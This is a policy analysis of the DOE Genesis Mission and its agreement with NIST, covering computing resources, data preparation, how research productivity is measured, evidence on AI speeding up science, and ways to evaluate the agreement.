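DOE's two largest supercomputers for open science were in service before the Mission began. They and the new machines run most of their AI calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

| Computer | Laboratory | Approximate number of GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 38,000 | In service before the Mission |
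| Aurora | Argonne | 64,000 | In service before the Mission |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 10,000 | Planned for 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 | Planned, with no firm date |

GPU counts are only a rough guide to computing power because newer chips are faster, especially for AI. Lockwood called Lux and Equinox "modest". Solstice would add much more, but the rejected $1.2 billion was meant to help run all three new machines and upgrade the buildings and power supplies they need. DOE will have to find that money elsewhere or rely more on its industrial partners.

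The government is also far behind industry, which has invested over $100 billion in new AI data centres, according to IFP. Gil has often spoken about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, but a few hundred GPUs would be enough for many NIST projects. Simulating thousands of candidate alloys may need a supercomputer, but the statistical models used to choose the next alloy to test can run on an ordinary computer.

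#### Did DOE meet the 270-day target?

The deadline for demonstrating a first working version of the Platform was 21 August 2026. In February, FedScoop reported that DOE was preparing to show a "minimum viable product", a basic, usable version, later in the year.

DOE presented the Platform at the July summit, a month before the deadline. Brian Spears, the Mission's technical director, said "we have a platform with a capital 'P' here today". But the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, and some attendees felt let down, according to FedScoop. Jens Dilling, who directs DOE's Jefferson laboratory, however, called it very impressive, although staff at the laboratory had built some of the components.

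DOE does not appear to have said that it met the target or named the challenge it used. The July presentation probably satisfies the order, which required the Secretary only to "seek" a demonstration. It is weaker evidence that the Platform was working for outside scientists by August, because a video can leave out the parts of a system that fail.

### How could a NIST researcher get access?

The agencies have not announced a special route for NIST staff to use DOE's supercomputers, AI models and software for building agents. The most direct way would be to join a project with a Genesis award, since DOE gives those teams access. A NIST scientist on such a team could use the Model Access Gateway, which offers models from several developers. Spears summarised the process as "Pick your model, generate a key". The key is a code that lets the scientist's own software send requests to the model.

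A NIST team without an award could compete for computer time. DOE's main annual competition, INCITE, awards large amounts of time on Frontier and Aurora, and the laboratories can approve smaller requests during the year. Scientists who publish their results normally pay nothing. But a competition suits a well-planned simulation better than a quick test of a new idea, because applicants may wait months for a decision.

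The memorandum could make this easier. DOE could reserve a block of computing time for joint projects or let NIST issue accounts to its own staff, but the agencies have not announced a decision to do either. NIST's researchers would still have to follow the laboratories' security rules, which can mean extra checks for the many foreign scientists who work at NIST as guests.

### Preparing NIST data for a model

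Sharing data may take longer than sharing computers. Gil told Wilkinson that "a huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing scientific datasets ready for AI. NIST's data are more carefully measured than most, but its scientists collected much of them for human readers, who can often work out what a badly labelled column means.

Suppose NIST wanted to contribute 20 years of hardness tests on steel. Its staff would have to do roughly the following:

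1. Check who owns the data. Some of the steel may have come from companies that gave NIST samples in confidence. NIST's standard reference data are also an exception to the rule that federal work has no copyright, and an outside partner may have rights in a joint database.
2. Put every result in the same form. There are several hardness scales, and a value of 200 on one of them is not the same as 200 on another.
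3. Add the missing details, such as each steel's composition and how long it spent in the furnace. Without them, a model cannot learn why two similar steels have different hardness.
4. Record the uncertainty of each result and the instrument that produced it.
5. Set some of the data aside for testing, and keep all the results from one piece of steel together, so that the test uses only steel that is new to the model.
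6. Load the data into the Platform with the right access controls and a version number, so that scientists can trace later corrections.

The uncertainties are one of the main reasons to use NIST's data. A common statistical method weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its uncertainty, so a result with 1% uncertainty counts 25 times as much as one with 5%. If the uncertainties are missing, the model gives both results equal weight and loses most of the benefit of NIST's extra care.

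NIST could contribute to the Genesis Open Models programme, in which DOE and its partners are building AI models for science that others can use. Argonne National Laboratory invited universities, companies, national laboratories and other research organisations to supply data and tests. The first application period closed on 14 August 2026, ten days after NIST announced the agreement, and neither agency has said whether NIST applied.

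Preparing datasets requires people who understand the original experiments. If a typical dataset took one scientist three months, preparing 100 would take 25 years of one scientist's work and cost about $6 million at $250,000 a year. AI can speed up converting files and flag values that look wrong, but it cannot recover a furnace temperature that nobody wrote down. Unlike NSF, NIST has not announced any money for preparing datasets.

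## How could anyone tell whether the agreement works?

The agreement works if NIST and the DOE Office of Science achieve something together that they would not have achieved separately. Outsiders cannot judge this yet, because the agencies have not named a joint project, a target or a starting point. The Mission's goal of doubling the productivity of American science is a poor substitute because it is vague and too large for one agreement to affect noticeably. Recent studies suggest that AI already saves scientists time but leaves many of them with more ideas than they can test. The two agencies could help most by making it easier to test those ideas.

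### What doubling in ten years means

If productivity doubles in ten years at a steady rate, it grows by about 7.2% a year and is about 41% higher after five years.

The goal has at least two versions, and neither has a unit or a baseline year. At the launch, the Department of Energy promised to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering". "Impact" could mean citations, new industries or lives saved. Darío Gil spoke instead of an engine that "doubles R&D productivity", according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). R&D includes product development, which companies mostly pay for themselves.

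The agreement could contribute very little to either. The National Science Foundation estimated that the United States spent about $940 billion on R&D in 2023. The Office of Science and NIST together have about $9.4 billion a year, or 1% of that. Even if the agreement doubled both agencies' productivity, the national average would rise by only about 1%, less than two months of growth at the rate the goal requires.

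### Why research productivity is hard to measure

Papers are the easiest output to count, but a scientist can split one result into three papers, and a paper that changes a field counts the same as one nobody reads. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the case against counting papers is older than AI.

AI makes the problem worse because it makes papers easier to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but that among papers written with AI help it went with lower quality. A reviewer who judged papers by their prose would now often be misled.

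Patents show that someone thought an invention was worth protecting. But companies also file them to block competitors, and much of the two agencies' work never leads to a patent. For example, NIST's silicon powder for calibrating X-ray instruments can improve measurements in laboratories around the world without producing any patents.

Output per researcher is closer to what most people mean by productivity. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the rate of technical progress by the number of researchers needed to achieve it. They found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the American economy fell by about 5% a year.

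If that decline continued, productivity in ten years would be about 60% of today's level. Doubling today's level in that time, which requires growth of about 7% a year, would mean reaching more than three times the level that the trend predicts.

Output per researcher can also rise for bad reasons. Suppose a budget cut removed 13% of the Office of Science's researchers, in line with the cut the administration proposed for 2027. If papers from earlier work kept appearing at the same rate, output per researcher would rise by 15% without any extra discoveries.

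The broadest measure is economic return. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the average return on a dollar of R&D in 2020 with a simple formula:

return = (g / r) / s

Here g is the growth in income per person that comes from innovation, r is the rate at which people discount future benefits, and s is the share of national income spent on R&D. With g at 1.8%, r at 5% and s at 2.7%, each dollar of R&D returns about $13. More cautious assumptions reduce this to about $4. Either figure is a good argument for funding research, but both are averages over the whole economy and several decades, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of a single programme or memorandum.

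### How DOE and the White House define success

Neither DOE nor OSTP appears to have published a way to measure the doubling. The White House order calls for the Mission to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research, which suggests an economic measure, but it gives no number or method.

Gil has defined success more concretely. According to the Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil*, he said in April 2026 that it would mean 50 to 100 breakthroughs within three to five years, each comparable to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists took 50 years to collect about 200,000 protein structures, and AlphaFold predicted 200 million in about two years.

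This would require at least ten such breakthroughs a year, an extraordinary rate given that AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize. It also leaves open who decides which breakthroughs are comparable to AlphaFold. Predicted structures are not equivalent to measured ones, so the thousandfold increase overstates the gain in knowledge. AI companies have recently solved well-known problems in mathematics without the Mission, so officials would need a rule for which breakthroughs to credit to the Mission.

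DOE mostly reports activity. It marked the first anniversary with counts of projects, institutions and applications, and announced that the Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge had come online in less than a year. These are reasonable milestones for a new programme, but they don't measure results. One project, GridFM 2.0, does have a performance target: it is supposed to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. Even so, the public will benefit only if the simulations help grid planners make better decisions.

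IFP criticised the Mission for this lack of focus. The order compares the Mission to the Manhattan Project, but IFP noted that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Mission has 26. It suggested that DOE answer questions such as how much the Mission should reduce electricity costs. This is good advice for the agreement too, because two or three specific results would be much easier to judge than its share of a national doubling.

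### Does AI speed up research?

AI very probably speeds up many research tasks. The evidence that it speeds up discovery is strong in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and weaker in laboratory science.

#### What scientists report

The most relevant survey is by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

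Someone who works 40 hours a week and saves seven can do the same work in 33 hours, or 21% more work in a full week. That gain equals a little under three years of growth at 7.2% a year. But Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spent a quarter of them on it would gain 15% rather than 21%.

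About 44% of the scientists surveyed also said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one.

Google sells AI and recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the nonprofit METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. Those tasks took 19% longer, yet the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how useful they are now, but it is still a reason to distrust self-reported time savings.

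Scientists' expectations are even weaker evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of surveyed scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three work for or with OpenAI, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the figure came from 250 people answering a hypothetical question.

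#### Why saved hours do not double output

A project can go only as fast as its slowest essential steps allow. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a materials project takes 12 months, with four spent on reading, analysis and writing and eight on making and measuring samples. If AI doubles the speed of the first part, the project takes ten months, and the team can do 1.2 times as many projects. Even if AI cuts the first part to zero, the project still takes eight months, and the team can do only 1.5 times as many. The team cannot double its output unless the laboratory work speeds up too.

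Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with this. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with the company's models. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used AI mostly for data analysis and writing, and hardly at all for the tasks AI is least able to do, most of which are physical.

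The researchers also used an economic model to estimate how much AI could increase output. In statistics and computer science, which need little laboratory work, AI's present abilities could roughly double output, and automating every non-physical step could raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts, but they suggest that the Mission's goal is realistic for some kinds of research and much harder for the materials science and biotechnology covered by the agreement.

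DOE's instruments and NIST's measurement methods could help with the physical part. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. A company that sells AI models has an interest in that view, but the survey and the disputed results from DOE's A-Lab support it.

#### What publication records show

Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing in preprints, the papers that scientists post online before peer review. They tracked 168,553 authors from January 2022 to July 2024 and compared the change in output among those who started using AI with the change among those who did not. If adopters went from 10 papers to 15 while similar non-adopters went from 10 to 11, the researchers would attribute four of the adopters' five additional papers to AI.

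| Preprint site | Main subjects | Estimated increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences | 59.8% |

At face value, the arXiv figure alone would cover more than four years of the Mission's target. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that other researchers found similar increases when they tested the method on data in which AI had no effect. Part of the problem may be that the method can identify people as AI users only when they post a paper, so the apparent start of their AI use tends to fall in a productive period. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link against this objection. Even a robust association would not prove that AI caused the increase, because the scientists chose whether to use it.

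Publishing more papers also does not necessarily mean publishing better ones. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) reports that social and behavioural scientists who used AI published more, but that AI use had a much smaller and less consistent effect on the standing of the journals they published in.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, identified another drawback. Across 41 million papers, scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but their work covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-on research. AI may draw scientists to subjects that already have plenty of data. Each scientist could then become more productive while science as a whole explores fewer topics. This is a particular risk for a programme that chooses its problems partly because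 AI can help with them.

*Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that science rewards speed and volume, which makes AI attractive whether or not it improves the work. It cites a 2025 survey in which only 22% of American researchers thought AI would improve the quality of their research.

#### Experiments

Experiments can show whether AI causes an improvement, but few have measured its effect on scientific discovery. In one field experiment, business consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, 25% faster and at about 30% higher quality, than those without it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that on a task just beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They used a model from 2023, and models can now do much more, but there is still a danger that people will trust AI on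 tasks it cannot yet do.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or research behind a materials science study that had seemed to provide the evidence the Mission needed, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in November 2024 that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. The figures are therefore not usable as evidence, and no comparable experiment in materials science seems to have replaced them.

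### What agreements between agencies achieve

DOE's partnership with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a useful precedent because it also combines one agency's data with the other's computers. Since 2016 the VA has placed copies of its clinical records and of genetic data from its Million Veteran Program in a secure part of Oak Ridge's computing centre. Approved researchers can analyse the data there with the Frontier supercomputer.

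The Department of Energy credits the partnership with more than 50 scientific publications on subjects such as suicide prevention, prostate and lung cancer, and heart failure. Some of the findings on suicide risk and prostate cancer have reached clinical practice. The partners have also trained AI models on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text.

Fifty papers in ten years is modest for two large departments. The clinical uses are better evidence of success, although DOE published no figures on how many veterans benefited. It is also unclear what the VA would have achieved with its own computers or a commercial cloud.

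The VA and DOE partnership probably benefited most from giving both sides something specific to do. The VA had a large dataset that it could not fully use alone, DOE had a secure place to put it, and the medical problems were clear. NIST and the Office of Science have not announced anything equivalent. The closest equivalent would be a shared collection of NIST's measurements and DOE's calculations on materials, which would raise fewer privacy problems than medical records.

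#### The GAO's eight practices

In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published eight leading practices for collaboration between agencies. The table applies them to the agreement. The last column contains suggestions, not plans that either agency has announced.

| GAO practice | What is public so far | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | Three fields and the Mission's doubling goal | One joint result in each field, with a date |
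| Ensure accountability | No measures or reporting plan | A baseline and a yearly public update |
| Bridge organisational cultures | Nothing, though the agencies' scientists have often worked together | Shared rules on data formats and authorship |
| Identify and sustain leadership | NIST quoted its director but named no coordinator | A coordinator and a deputy at each agency |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | "Complementary resources", with no details | A list of who supplies what |
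| Include relevant participants | No laboratory, university or company named | Early involvement of the contractors that run DOE's laboratories |
| Leverage resources and information | No money, computing time or datasets announced | Reserved time on instruments and supercomputers |
| Develop and update written agreements | A signed memorandum that neither agency appears to have published | Publication, followed by project agreements |

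The agreement's unpublished text may already follow several of these practices, as the 2024 memorandum on AI safety did. But naming a coordinator is not enough, since the one NIST named in 2024 left about six months later.

The GAO's eight practices are sensible, but they describe how agencies should organise their work. Two agencies could follow all of them and still choose a scientific problem that AI cannot help with.

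### A fair test of the agreement

The agencies could start by setting a goal that requires work from both of them. For example, they could commit to using NIST's measurement methods to check 100 materials from DOE's robotic laboratories by August 2028, and to publishing all the results, including failures. The number is only illustrative, but anyone could tell whether the agencies had met this goal, unlike NIST's tenfold goal for drones.

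They would also have to show that the memorandum made a difference. NIST and DOE scientists developed CAMEO and improved superconducting qubits without it, so a list of joint papers would be weak evidence. A project that used something new, such as instrument time that DOE had reserved for NIST, would be better evidence.

If more teams qualified for this help than the agencies could support, choosing among them by lottery could provide stronger evidence. Suppose a typical project takes 12 months to reach an independently confirmed result, and the times usually vary by about four months either way. With 20 teams that get the help and 20 that don't, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 months. The agencies could detect a fall from 12 months to eight, but not a fall to 11. They could easily detect a fall to six months, which would match the Mission's ambition.

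This test would measure the combined effect of AI and better access to instruments. To separate the two effects, the agencies could give some teams access to the instruments but no additional AI tools. That would require more teams, which may be too much to expect from an agreement with no announced budget. Recording how long projects take, starting now, would cost little and give later evaluators a baseline.

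### The first annual report

Section 6 of the White House order requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the president within one year and annually after that. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. It goes through the science adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget, and it must cover six subjects:

- the Platform's status and capabilities;
- progress in connecting DOE's laboratories with other federal research partners;
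- who is using the Platform, including students, and any related training;
- research results, including "measurable scientific advances", publications and prototypes;
- partnerships with companies and any commercial results;
- any further legal powers or help from other agencies that the Mission needs.

By early December 2026, neither DOE nor the White House appeared to have published the report or confirmed that the Secretary had delivered it. DOE released an anniversary fact sheet on the day of the deadline that covers some of the same subjects, but did not present it as the report. The order does not require publication, so the Secretary may have delivered the report on time without making it public.

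The agreement with NIST would fit under the second subject, but the order does not require the Secretary to mention it. The order also does not require any measure of productivity, so the Secretary could comply fully every year without showing whether American science was on course to double its productivity. Congress could correct this in any law establishing the Mission by requiring a public report with a fixed baseline and a separate account of each participating agency's contributions.
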